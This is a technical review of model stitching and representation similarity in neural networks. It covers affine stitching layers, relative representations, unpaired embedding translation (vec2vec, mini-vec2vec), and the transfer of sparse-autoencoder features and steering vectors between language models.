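A score of 100% means that the late layers of an ImageNet classifier can produce any of their thousand labels from inputs that carry no information about the things the labels refer to. It doesn't mean that noise is a better input than photographs. Tight clusters of noise are much easier to sort, so the score can't be compared directly with the intact receiver's score on photographs.

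Another experiment shows that a stitch can work even when it matches every concept with the wrong one. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently, because it can tell them apart. Yet at the later cuts, the stitched network was as accurate on the shifted labels as the original was on the true ones.

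Networks that produce pictures instead of labels can give similar results. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses a picture to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from them. Smith and colleagues stitched an encoder trained on pictures of clothes to a decoder trained on digits, and the combined network turned photographs of bags and coats into recognisable digits.

These results also weaken the claim that a negative penalty means the sender's representation is better. The colour-patch sender raised the shape receiver's score from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the shape sender raised the colour-patch receiver's score from 68.6% to 98.5%. The two representations cannot both be better than each other. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, however, the benefit grew with the amount of data the sender was trained on, which gives those results some independent support.

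In most of these experiments, Smith and colleagues changed the task after training the receiver. Ordinary stitching experiments keep the task fixed, so a defender of stitching could object that the comparison is unfair. But the first experiment, with coloured digits, and the experiments with distant layers used tasks that both networks could already do.

### Why separable clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think these stitches work because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, whatever the clusters are based on. Algebra shows why such clusters would be enough for a stitch to work.

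Suppose the sender's activations form *k* tight clusters, one for each class, with centres *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ. Choose any targets *t*₁, …, *t*ₖ among the receiver's activations, such as a typical activation for each label. The centres are affinely independent if the *k* − 1 arrows from *c*₁ to the other centres all point in independent directions, meaning that no arrow is a combination of the rest. Some matrix *M* then sends each arrow *c*ᵢ − *c*₁ to *t*ᵢ − *t*₁. Set the constant vector to *b* = *t*₁ − *Mc*₁, and

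*Mc*ᵢ + *b* = *t*ᵢ for every *i*.

An affine map can therefore send the centres to any targets. In a space with at least *k* − 1 dimensions, *k* random points are almost always affinely independent. Ten classes need nine dimensions and a thousand classes need 999. The last layers of the networks in these experiments have 512 or 2,048 dimensions.

Individual inputs don't fall exactly on the centres. The stitch maps an activation *c*ᵢ + *e* to *t*ᵢ + *Me*, and the answer is right as long as that point is in the region the receiver labels *i*. Tighter clusters should therefore stitch better. When Smith and colleagues doubled the spread of the random clusters, accuracy at one cut in a digit network fell from 99.7% to 96.0%, below the intact network's 98%. Fewer classes also made stitching easier. With two clusters, the stitch into the ImageNet classifier reached 100% accuracy after one pass through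 the training data.

The toy networks from the first section show how this can go wrong. Network A has the dog at (3, 1), the cat at (2, 2) and the jellyfish at (0, −4), and the correct map to network B turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*y*, *x*). But the affine map

(*x*, *y*) → (4.375*x* − 1.625*y* − 7.5, −1.625*x* + 0.375*y* + 4.5)

sends A's dog to B's jellyfish, A's jellyfish to B's dog, and A's cat to B's cat. If someone swapped the labels "dog" and "jellyfish" in the training data, task-loss matching could settle on this map, and the stitched network would make no mistakes.

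Testing the network on a new animal would reveal the problem, but testing it on new photographs of dogs, cats and jellyfish would not, because they would fall into the same three clusters. Suppose the wolf is at (4, 1) in A, next to the dog, and therefore at (−1, 4) in B. The false map puts it at about (8.4, −1.6), where the nearest of B's three original animals is the jellyfish. Stitching experiments normally use new pictures from the old classes, which test a translation much less strictly than new classes would.

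The proof applies directly only where an activation is a single list of numbers. In a convolutional network's earlier layers, the stitching layer must treat every patch of the image the same way, so it has less freedom. This may partly explain why random clusters failed at the first two cuts into the ImageNet classifier, although Smith and colleagues suspect that longer training would have helped.

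At the final cut, only one layer of the receiver remains, and it contributes almost nothing. It multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, with one row for each label, and adds a constant. After stitching, the sender's activation *a* is multiplied by *WM*. If the rows of *W* are independent, a suitable *M* can make *WM* any matrix of the right size. The stitched network can therefore become any linear classifier of the sender's activations. This makes it a linear probe, which shows only that information is present.

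The last column of cuts in the table fits this, since accuracy at that cut mostly reflects how good the sender is. The ImageNet sender scored 74.3% when stitched into the stylised network, close to the 76.1% it scores alone, though the stylised network scores only 60.2% on the same photographs. The stylised sender scored 49.2%, somewhat below the 56.2% it scores alone and far below its ImageNet receiver's score.

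Unlike stitches near the input, stitches near the output fail with most untrained senders, but they work with any sender that separates the classes, however it does so. Whether untrained senders fail also depends on the task. Smith and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of untrained networks. The classifiers separated colour patches perfectly at every layer, but their accuracy on greyscale digits fell from 98% near the input to 83% near the output.

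Weakening the stitching layer does not solve the problem. Smith and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the layer's weights towards zero, and the colour network still stitched into a digit network with at least 99.9% accuracy. A much stronger penalty prevented this but also stopped the colour network from stitching to itself.

### Why a failed stitch is also ambiguous

A failed stitch might seem easier to interpret. Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching is still good evidence when it fails, because the method allows any mapping that produces the right answer, and training evidently found none.

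This is true only if the training is reliable. In the stitch from DINOv2 to SigLIP 2 near the input, task-loss matching reached only 25.1%, while Mai and colleagues got 49.4% from direct matching with the same kind of stitching layer, so task-loss matching had failed to find a much better map. Balogh and Jelasity partly avoid this risk by starting each stitching layer from the direct-matching solution instead of random weights.

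A stitch can also fail because the sender is less accurate. Smith and colleagues suggest this for the stylised network, which did poorly even on the pictures it was trained on. Or the two models may contain the same information, but the relationship between them may be too complicated for an affine map. None of these failures would show that the models have different concepts.

### Matching the receiver's own activations

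Balogh and Jelasity suggest using direct matching instead. This deals with the shifted digits, because the receiver's own activation for a 7 is far from its activation for an 8. In their experiments, whenever direct matching gave a high score, the detectors also classified the stitched activations as normal.

Direct matching was less good at identifying corresponding layers in separately trained networks. For ResNet-18 it picked the right layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for task-loss matching and 96% for CKA. For the transformers it was right 12% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing among twelve layers.

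Matching activations directly can also be too strict a test. Hernandez and colleagues trained stitching layers to imitate the receiver's activations, and the stitched networks did badly on the task even after thirty passes through the data, whereas task-loss matching had needed only four. They suggest that only some directions in activation space matter for the answer, and that a stitching layer trained without information about the task cannot prioritize those directions.

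Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe a compromise called functional latent alignment. It compares the stitched network with the intact receiver at the cut and at a series of later layers, stopping just before the answer. At each of these layers *l* it measures the relative error

‖stitched activation − receiver's activation‖ / ‖receiver's activation‖,

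and it trains the stitching layer to make the average of these errors small. A mismatch at the cut then matters more if the later layers amplify it, and matters less if they ignore it.

To test these methods, Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 pictures with added coloured pixels that gave away the category. This sender did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures, so it had learned to rely on the pixels. The receiver had learned from ordinary pictures. The team trained and tested the stitching layer on pictures with the added pixels, which both networks could classify. In the deep layers, task-loss matching, direct matching and functional latent alignment all gave the two networks high similarity scores.

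All three methods fail for much the same reason. In these pictures, the coloured pixel for "cat" appears exactly when there is a cat, so the sender's cluster for the pixel contains the same pictures as the receiver's cluster for cats, and an affine map can map one cluster onto the other. Imitating the receiver more closely doesn't help when the two clues always appear together.

### Inputs that look the same to the sender

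Athanasiadis and colleagues' own solution, invariance-aware stitching, makes new inputs that separate the clues. A network's invariances are the input changes that leave its activations the same. For example, a network that recognises only colours has the same activations for a red picture whichever digit it shows.

For each training picture *x*, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the resulting image, *x*′, produces almost the same activation in the sender at the cut as *x* does. They train the stitching layer on these artificial images, using the intact receiver's response to *x*′ as the target, and then test the stitched network on ordinary pictures.

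If the sender and receiver have the same invariances, the receiver also responds to *x*′ much as it does to *x*, and the stitching layer learns a useful map. Suppose the sender recognises colour and the receiver recognises shape. An image made to match a red 0 would have the right colour but would not necessarily contain a 0. The receiver's response would then have little to do with zeros, so the stitching layer would have nothing consistent to learn. The method must use the receiver's responses as targets, because the correct labels would be the same for *x* and *x*′ and would not reveal the disagreement.

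Athanasiadis and colleagues compared four senders with the same receiver: the receiver itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a self-supervised network, and the network that relied on coloured pixels. For each picture, they measured how closely the stitched network's predictions agreed with the intact receiver's. With standard stitching, all four senders showed high agreement in the deep layers. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell more steeply for each successive sender, and it quickly fell to chance for the pixel network.

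Invariance-aware stitching also did better when neither network had relied on the pixels. In another experiment, the sender and receiver learned different tasks from pictures without the pixels. The researchers then added the pixels to the pictures used to train and test the stitching layer, swapped the pixel patterns between categories in the test pictures, and measured how far agreement fell. With every standard method, the stitching layer used the pixels to some extent, even though neither network had learned to use them. Invariance-aware stitching mostly prevented this.

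Adversarial training teaches networks to resist faint noise that can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster. In standard stitching on clean pictures, networks trained this way, called robust networks, looked much like ordinary ones. Invariance-aware stitching found clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination. Ordinary networks seem to share less than the early stitching results implied, because each one ignores different things.

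Invariance-aware stitching is the best of these replies to Smith and colleagues, but it has limits. Athanasiadis and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and they note that there is no independent measure of true similarity to check their scores against. Their favoured training methods also varied with the type of network, and in one large transformer a version of the test failed to show that a network was identical to itself. The artificial images may be unlike anything either model would ever be given, so two models could agree about every real dog and still disagree about these images. A poor score may therefore show only that a shared concept breaks down in strange cases.

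### Requiring good stitches in both directions

Almudévar and Ortega defend stitching in a more limited role. They ask what information two representations, *Z*₁ and *Z*₂, contain about a set of labels *Y*, and define the two as functionally similar if

*I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) = *I*(*Z*₁; *Y* | *Z*₂) = 0.

Here *I*(*Z*₂; *Y* | *Z*₁) is the information that *Z*₂ adds about the label *Y* once *Z*₁ is known. They prove that this condition holds exactly when perfect stitches exist in both directions, assuming that each receiver makes the best possible use of its own activations and that the stitching layer can be as complex as necessary. For a limited stitching layer, they prove a similar result about usable information, which is the information that networks of the permitted kind can extract.

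Requiring stitches to work in both directions would address much of the problem raised by Hernandez and colleagues' findings. They found that late layers stitched into early ones, but early layers stitched much less well into late ones, so most distant pairs would fail this test.

The definition does not distinguish a model that uses colour from one that uses shape. When every digit has its own colour, colour or shape alone is enough to determine the label, so neither representation adds anything to the other and the definition counts them as similar. Stitching also worked in both directions. With a cut near the input, the colour sender raised the shape receiver's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%, and the shape sender kept the colour receiver at 100%. Stitching in both directions can show that two models contain the same information about the labels, but not that they got it from the same features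 of the world.

A more detailed task would help. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations are similar for a detailed set of labels, they are also similar for any coarser set made by merging those labels. The most detailed task is to reconstruct the whole input. For the coloured digits, a researcher could vary colour and digit independently and ask for both, which makes a hundred combinations. A representation that contained only colour would have to guess the digit, and would be right about one time in ten.

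### What a stitch must do to count as evidence

A convincing test of whether two image models share the concept of a dog would leave dogs out when fitting the stitching layer. A researcher would fit the layer on images of other things, without labels, and then check whether it maps the sender's activations for dogs to where the receiver represents dogs. The shifted digits and random clusters could pass this test only by luck, because nothing about the old clusters determines where a new one should go.

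The map also needs to be fitted on enough different kinds of input. In a space of *d* dimensions, an affine map can send any *d* + 1 affinely independent points to any targets, so ten categories, or even five hundred, barely test a map between layers of 512 numbers. The researcher could use many more kinds of input than there are dimensions, or restrict the map to rotations. Rotations preserve distances, so no rotation could swap the dog and the jellyfish in the toy example while keeping the cat in place, because the cat is 1.4 units from the dog and 6.3 from the jellyfish.

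The test pictures should separate clues that normally go together. If dogs usually appear on grass, the researcher needs pictures of dogs on sand and pictures of grass without dogs. The stitch should work in both directions, and it should do better than stitches from untrained senders and random clusters, as well as the self-stitch control. A stitch is more informative in the middle of the network than at either end. Finally, both models should treat the same inputs as dogs, at least among pictures that either might plausibly encounter.

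None of the image experiments described so far meets all these conditions. The closest is probably the stitch that Mai and colleagues fitted on general images, without labels, and then tested on satellite photographs, since it worked on categories that weren't used to fit it. But they trained a new classifier on top of the stitched model for the satellite photographs, so the result shows that the categories remained separable in the stitched activations, not that the stitch gave each category the same activations the receiver would have produced.

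## Can models be matched without training a connecting layer?

A trained stitching layer can produce a match between networks that have little in common, so some researchers do without one. They describe each input in terms that don't depend on either network's coordinates. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, the study in which Moschella and colleagues saw the coordinates of handwritten digits change from one training run to the next, introduced a simple way of doing this. ("Latent space" is another name for activation space.)

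### Describing an input by its similarity to anchors

The method starts with a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors, that both networks can process. For two image models, these might be a few hundred photographs. Each network computes its own activations for the anchors. Its relative representation of a new input *x* is then a list of similarities:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*e*, *a*₁), cos(*e*, *a*₂), …, cos(*e*, *a*ₖ)).

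Here *e* is the network's activation for *x*, and *a*₁ to *a*ₖ are its activations for the *k* anchors. The cosine of the angle between two activations is

cos(*e*, *a*) = *e · a* / (‖*e*‖ ‖*a*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means length. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In both networks' lists, the first number is the similarity to the first anchor, the second is the similarity to the second anchor, and so on. The lists can therefore be compared even when the activations can't, and they have the same length however many dimensions each network has.

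To stitch two networks, the researchers train the receiver's late layers on relative representations computed from its own early layers. They then swap in the sender's early layers, compute similarities to the same anchors, and test the combined network without further training. They call this zero-shot stitching.

### Which differences the description removes

Suppose one network's activations are a rotated or reflected copy of another's. A matrix *Q* that rotates or reflects a space satisfies *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. So

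(*Qe*) · (*Qa*) = *e*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qa* = *e · a*.

Lengths stay the same for the same reason, and so does the cosine. Doubling every activation multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by four, so the cosine is again unchanged. Other changes do affect it, as a two-dimensional example shows.

| Change to the whole space | Input | Anchors | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |
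| Rotate by 90 degrees and double | (−8, 6) | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Stretch the first axis threefold | (9, 4) | (3, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.91, 0.41) |
| Add 1 to every number | (4, 5) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (0.91, 0.98) |

Many networks already centre their activations, and a researcher can always remove a shift like the one in the last row by subtracting the average. An affine stitching layer could also undo a stretch, but a relative representation cannot, so zero-shot stitching works only if the angles between activations are nearly the same in both networks. Moschella and colleagues state this as their core assumption.

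### Words, pictures and languages

The first test used Word2Vec and FastText, two older systems that were trained on different text and assign each English word a single point. The researchers took about 20,000 words in both vocabularies and chose 300 of them at random as anchors. For each word, they ranked every description in one system by how close it was to the word's description in the other. The score was 1 if the same word's description came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. The average was 0.00 with raw coordinates. With relative representations it was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, so the closest description usually belonged to the same word.

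The two systems matched less closely on each word's neighbours. The researchers listed the ten nearest words in each system, then divided the number of words on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other, equivalent to sharing five or six words out of ten, usually including the word itself. Small shifts can change which words make the top ten, so some of this mismatch may be trivial.

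Two image transformers did worse on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their relative representations of the same picture had an average cosine of 0.97, but the score for finding the same picture was only about 0.3, and the neighbour overlap was 0.11, or about two shared neighbours out of ten. With so many pictures in each category, the representations of different pictures may be almost alike, so the average cosine can be high even if the two models match on little more than categories.

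Zero-shot stitching tests whether the late layers can use these descriptions. In one experiment, Moschella and colleagues trained the same picture-compressing autoencoders five times from different random starts, then combined the encoder from one run with the decoder from another. With raw activations, the average reconstruction error was about 101. With relative representations it was 8.2, compared with 2.8 when the encoder and decoder came from the same run.

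They also combined language models of different designs and languages. The table shows F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy and have a maximum of 100. The review task was to tell good product reviews from bad ones, so guessing would score about 50.

| Task | Stitched, raw activations | Stitched, relative | Not stitched, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of question, four English models | 21.5 | 75.9 | 88.1 |
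| Topic of encyclopedia entry, four English models | 7.0 | 80.5 | 97.4 |
| Reviews, Spanish sender, English receiver | 43.7 | 82.8 | 90.1 |
| Reviews, French sender, English receiver | 54.4 | 78.5 | 90.1 |
| Reviews, Japanese sender, English receiver | 48.7 | 65.7 | 90.1 |

For the reviews, the anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The researchers repeated the test using 768 Wikipedia sentences available in all four languages as anchors, and the scores were 78.5 for Spanish, 70.4 for French and 66.3 for Japanese. The match therefore held, with some loss, when the anchors were a different kind of text from the reviews. Stitching worked less well for finer distinctions. On ImageNet's thousand categories, stitches between four image models scored between 31 and 62, while the unstitched models scored between 73 and 82.

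These successes are harder to explain away than those of trained stitches. Smith and colleagues got random clusters to work by training a layer to send each cluster to the right answer, but zero-shot stitching has no such layer. Zero-shot stitching would also fail if one network's 7s matched the other's 8s, because the anchors determine which digit is which. Maiorca, whose 2026 thesis reviews this research, similarly notes that stitching accuracy is most likely to mislead when researchers optimise for it directly.

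The reply doesn't cover the coloured digits, though. Suppose the colour network and the shape network both put the ten classes in tight, equally spaced clusters around the average. The cosine between any two cluster centres is then −1/9 in both networks. Whether a network uses colour or shape, a picture of a 7 has a similarity of about 1 to an anchor that is a 7 and about −1/9 to an anchor of any other digit. The relative representations would match and the stitch would work. As with trained stitching, the researcher needs anchors and test pictures in which colour and shape don't always indicate the same digit.

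### Translating one space directly into another

A practical drawback of relative representations is that the receiver's late layers must be trained to use them. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the anchors to calculate a map from the sender's activations to the receiver's, so the original late layers still work. This is direct matching, but most kinds of map can be calculated with a formula rather than learned through gradual training.

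Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' activations for the anchors, with one row per anchor. If one model has fewer dimensions, the researchers add zeros to its activations until the dimensions match. They also rescale every coordinate to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then find the rotation or reflection *R* that minimizes ‖*XR* − *Y*‖. Singular value decomposition factors *X*ᵀ*Y* into *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where *U* and *V* are rotations or reflections and Σ only stretches. The best *R* is *UV*ᵀ, which leaves out the stretch.

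Maiorca and colleagues tried this with several pretrained image models and language models, each with a simple classifier on top. The table shows average accuracy over the possible combinations.

| Task | Not stitched | Raw activations | Relative | Affine map | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 95% | 16% | 80% | 92% | 93% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 76% | 7% | 30% | 68% | 71% |
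| Type of question | 87% | 20% | 36% | 82% | 79% |
| Topic of encyclopedia entry | 78% | 7% | 16% | 66% | 66% |

Rotations did about as well as affine maps, which are far more flexible. This suggests that these models arrange their inputs in nearly the same shape. However, the researchers also rescaled each coordinate separately, which is a kind of stretch, so the match didn't come from rotation alone. When they instead rescaled each whole activation to a length of one, the rotation scored 91%, 68%, 77% and 60% on the four tasks.

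Relative representations did much worse here than in the earlier experiments on questions and encyclopedia entries, which used fewer models. How well the method works evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

A rotation does not always fully align the activations of two networks, even when they are copies of the same network. Maiorca and colleagues trained an image autoencoder twice and used 1,000 anchors to translate between the copies. On handwritten digits, the translated activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 with the correct ones when the map was affine and 0.90 when it was a rotation, though the rebuilt images were about equally good. Maiorca and colleagues conclude that the two spaces differ by more than a rotation, so a method that allows only rotations can underestimate what two networks share.

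### Anchors as a phrasebook

Using anchors requires knowing in advance which inputs to one model are equivalent to which inputs to the other. This is easy for two image models, since both can process the same photograph. For the Spanish and English reviews, translation software supplied the equivalents. Maiorca calls this pairing correspondence and treats it as the basic ingredient of all fourteen methods in the thesis. Without it, nothing determines which part of one network's space matches the part where the other network represents cats.

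One of the fourteen methods gets comparable results with about a tenth as many known pairs, by starting from a few and finding more itself. But the anchors need to be varied, because distinctions they don't cover can disappear. Suppose a network has three dimensions and the anchors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The inputs (3, 4, 12) and (3, 4, −12) are far apart, yet both have the relative representation (0.23, 0.31). If the sign of the third number recorded a concept, no receiver could recover it from the relative representation. The loss might go unnoticed if the receiver's task didn't require that concept.

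In Maiorca's thesis, accuracy falls by 3 to 20 points when one method converts relative representations back into the receiver's own coordinates so that its original classifier can use them. Maiorca also notes that there is no formal theory of when such matching should work. He expects it to fail for models trained on unrelated subjects, but none of the fourteen methods was tested on such models. This gap is important because a method that also matched unrelated models would provide little evidence of shared concepts.

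### Matching with no known pairs

A more ambitious approach matches two networks by shape alone, without needing to show them the same inputs. In the toy networks A and B, the dog, cat and jellyfish form the same triangle, and its three sides all have different lengths. Someone who had B's three points without their labels could work out which was which by measuring the sides and comparing them with A's.

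Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated text embeddings between models without training on pairs, which are embeddings of the same passage from two models. A text embedding is a single activation that represents a whole passage, and search systems use it to find passages with similar meanings. The researchers conjecture that models with the same training objective and type of data become so alike that a translation can be learned without any pairs, which is a stronger form of the Platonic representation hypothesis.

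Their method, vec2vec, uses small networks to convert each model's embeddings into a shared space and out again. Four requirements guide the training:

- Translated embeddings should look like genuine ones. A separate network tries to tell them apart, and the translator has to fool it.
- An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own model should come back unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other model's space and back should also come back unchanged.
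- The dot product between two embeddings should be the same after translation as before.

The first requirement alone would allow a map that swapped dogs with jellyfish, as long as the overall cloud of points looked right. The last requirement makes such a swap much harder. When Jha and colleagues removed either of the last two requirements, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to 0%.

They trained each translator on a million passages per model, with no passage shared between the two models. To test it, they ran both models on new passages and checked whether each translated embedding was closer to the other model's embedding of the same passage than to any other candidate. Three of their five main models were built on BERT and could be matched with each other almost perfectly without translation, presumably because of their common origin. The results below exclude pairs drawn from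 these three.

| Test texts | Candidates | Correct match ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| As in training, but translating to or from CLIP | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The first row is striking because guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. The translations also preserved some of the content. For some pairs of models, software that reconstructs text from embeddings could recover information from up to 80% of a set of company emails. Someone who stole a database of embeddings might therefore be able to read part of it without access to the model that made them.

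The lower rows show how far the match extends. CLIP, unlike the other models, learned partly from images, and some translations involving it failed completely. Medical records contain many terms that are rare in the training text. Translations still preserve concepts such as "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition that never appears in that text, which Jha and colleagues take as evidence that the shared space is universal. But when they used embeddings translated between models with different bases to list a patient's ten most likely conditions, the list included a correct one for only 9–36% of records, compared with 76–100% for untranslated embeddings from a single model.

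Training was also unreliable. For one pair of models with different bases, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy, so the team trained several times and kept the best result.

### How much the shape has to match

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, got better results with a much simpler method, which shows more clearly why matching without pairs is possible. It builds its own phrasebook:

1. Sort each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and find their centres.
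2. For each model, make a table of the cosines between the centres.
3. Find the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables agree best.
4. Use the paired centres as anchors. With the resulting relative representations, pair each passage in one set with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other.
5. Fit a rotation to these rough pairs, then repeatedly improve the pairs and the fit.

Because the clusters and their pairing vary from run to run, the method repeats the first three steps 30 times and combines the anchors. The final map averages several rotations, so it is linear and close to a rotation.

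With about 26,000 passages per model, again none of them shared, the correct match ranked first 96–100% of the time for every pair of Jha and colleagues' five main models. Some of vec2vec's failures must therefore have come from its training method. The whole process took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor.

Dar's result is good evidence that these five models arrange text in much the same shape. A near-rotation can do little to create a match that isn't already there, the method used no labels, and the test passages were new. The match is only approximate, though. After Dar subtracted each model's average embedding, the cosine between a translated embedding and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71. That was close enough to pick the right passage out of 8,192, but finer distinctions could be lost.

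The method assumes that both sets of passages come from the same source. If one model's embeddings came from recipes and the other's from court judgments, the clusters would not correspond, but the method could still pair the tables by the best available fit. The models were also trained for similar purposes. Developers train text-embedding models specifically to put passages with similar meanings close together, so a common shape partly results from this training. The layers inside a chatbot or a game-playing system are not required to arrange passages this way.

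A shape can also match in more than one way. If the dog and the cat were equally far from the jellyfish, a reflection could swap them without changing any distance, and comparing shapes would not reveal the mistake. An exact symmetry is unlikely with thousands of varied passages, but near-symmetries could still cause closely related concepts to be mismatched. Jha and colleagues could measure their errors, as could Dar, because they could run both models on the same test passages. Without at least a few known pairs like these, nobody could confirm that an unpaired translation was correct.

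## Do language models share individual features?

Two language models could arrange a million passages in nearly the same way even if one of them had no feature for sarcasm, because one missing feature barely changes a similarity score computed over whole passages. To compare individual features, researchers first have to find them. They can't read them off single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

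### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of features, even when the activation has only a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. Given an activation *a*, the autoencoder works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a strength for every feature, *Ea* + *c*. Here *E* is a matrix with one row per feature, and *c* is a constant vector.
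2. A sparsity rule sets most of the strengths to zero. The TopK rule, for example, keeps only the *k* largest, where *k* might be 32 or 128.
3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its strength *f*ᵢ and adds up the results: *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*, where *g* is another constant vector.

Training adjusts all these numbers to bring the sum close to *a*. It uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. They read the passages where the feature is most active, or ask another language model to describe those passages and check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in new text.

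The sparsity rule favours descriptions that use few features. Suppose a dictionary for two-dimensional activations contains the directions (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "wet" and (0.6, 0.8) for "wet dog". The activation (3, 4) can be described as 3 units of "dog" plus 4 of "wet", or as 5 units of "wet dog" alone. A sparse autoencoder limited to one feature would use "wet dog".

### How a steering vector tests a feature

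A feature may describe an activation well without affecting what the model writes. Researchers can test for an effect by adding a steering vector to the model's activations to push its output toward a chosen concept.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used steering vectors to change the language of a model's answers. They took 100 pairs of matching texts in English and another language, say French. They subtracted the model's average activation on the English tokens (words or pieces of words) from its average on the French ones, then scaled the difference to a length of one. Call the result *v*, and let *z* be the average strength along *v* in French text. As the model writes, they replace each activation *a* with

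*a* + (*z* − *a · v*)*v*.

If an activation has a strength of 2 along *v* and *z* is 7, this adds 5*v* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* unchanged. If *v* captures how the model represents French, the model should answer in French even if the prompt doesn't ask for it.

### Carrying features from one model to another

Chen and colleagues' main question was whether features found in one language model also work in another. They used three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger member of the same family. For each pair they trained two affine maps together: *U*, which maps the small model's activations up to the large model's space, and *D*, which maps the large model's activations down. If *a* and *h* are the two models' activations for the same token, the training loss is

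*M*(*U*(*a*), *h*) + *M*(*D*(*h*), *a*) + α*M*(*D*(*U*(*a*)), *a*) + α*M*(*U*(*D*(*h*)), *h*),

where *M* is the mean squared difference. The first two terms are direct matching in each direction. The other two, weighted by α, encourage each map to undo the other.

They then stitched the models together and measured how well the stitched networks predicted the next token in ordinary web text. The table gives the prediction loss (lower is better). The percentages compare each stitched network with the intact model that supplies its final layers.

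| Small and large model | Intact small | Intact large | Small → large | Large → small | Large → small → large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 (+27%) | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.29 (+4.7%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 (+11%) | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 2.81 (+1.4%) |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 (+39%) | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 2.66 (+13%) |

The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The stitched Gemma network had a loss of 3.28, compared with 2.36 for the intact 9B model, so it typically assigned the right token about 40% of the probability that the intact model did. For GPT-2 small to medium, the figure is about 73%.

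Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the result. This fits the GPT-2 pair, where the upward stitch scored almost the same as GPT-2 small alone. But in the other two pairs the upward stitch did worse than either intact model, so the maps must also have lost something the small model had.

Mapping the small model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1% in every pair. This is weak evidence of shared features, because the larger space has room for a copy of the smaller one, whatever features the larger model has.

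The one-way stitches are better evidence than many of the image stitches because their maps were fitted to match activations rather than to produce correct predictions. Ordinary text also contains far too many kinds of input for an affine map to send each one to an arbitrary place. But the models in each pair learned from the same data and divide text into the same tokens, so they were more likely than most pairs to be similar.

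The two maps let a dictionary trained on the small model work on the large one. *D* maps the large model's activation down, the small model's autoencoder runs on the result, and *U* maps the output back up. Composing affine maps gives another affine map, so the whole chain is itself a sparse autoencoder for the large model. If *P* is the matrix in *U* and *Q* is the matrix in *D*, the encoder matrix *E* becomes *EQ* and each feature direction *d*ᵢ becomes *Pd*ᵢ.

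The carried dictionary did better than a random one but much worse than one trained on the large model. In the Gemma pair, it left 42% of the variance in the 9B model's activations unexplained, partly because its features can span only as many dimensions as the small model has. In the Pythia pair, however, starting from the carried dictionary reduced the computation needed to train a highly accurate dictionary for the larger model by 30–50% compared with training from scratch.

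Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, carried over better. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M for eight yes-or-no tasks, then mapped the 160M model's activations into the smaller model's space and applied the probes there. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the 160M model itself.

### Which features carry over

Steering vectors gave mixed results. Chen and colleagues computed vectors in one Gemma model, mapped them into the other and tested them on 163 prompts. For some languages the transferred vector worked about as well as the receiving model's own, and for others it had almost no effect, with few cases in between. Vectors for more common languages tended to work better. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages.

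In the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues also compared features for structure with features for meaning. They had a language model rewrite sentences such as "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" with the same structure but different content, such as "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They counted a feature as structural if it was active on every version, and as semantic otherwise. A feature for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic.

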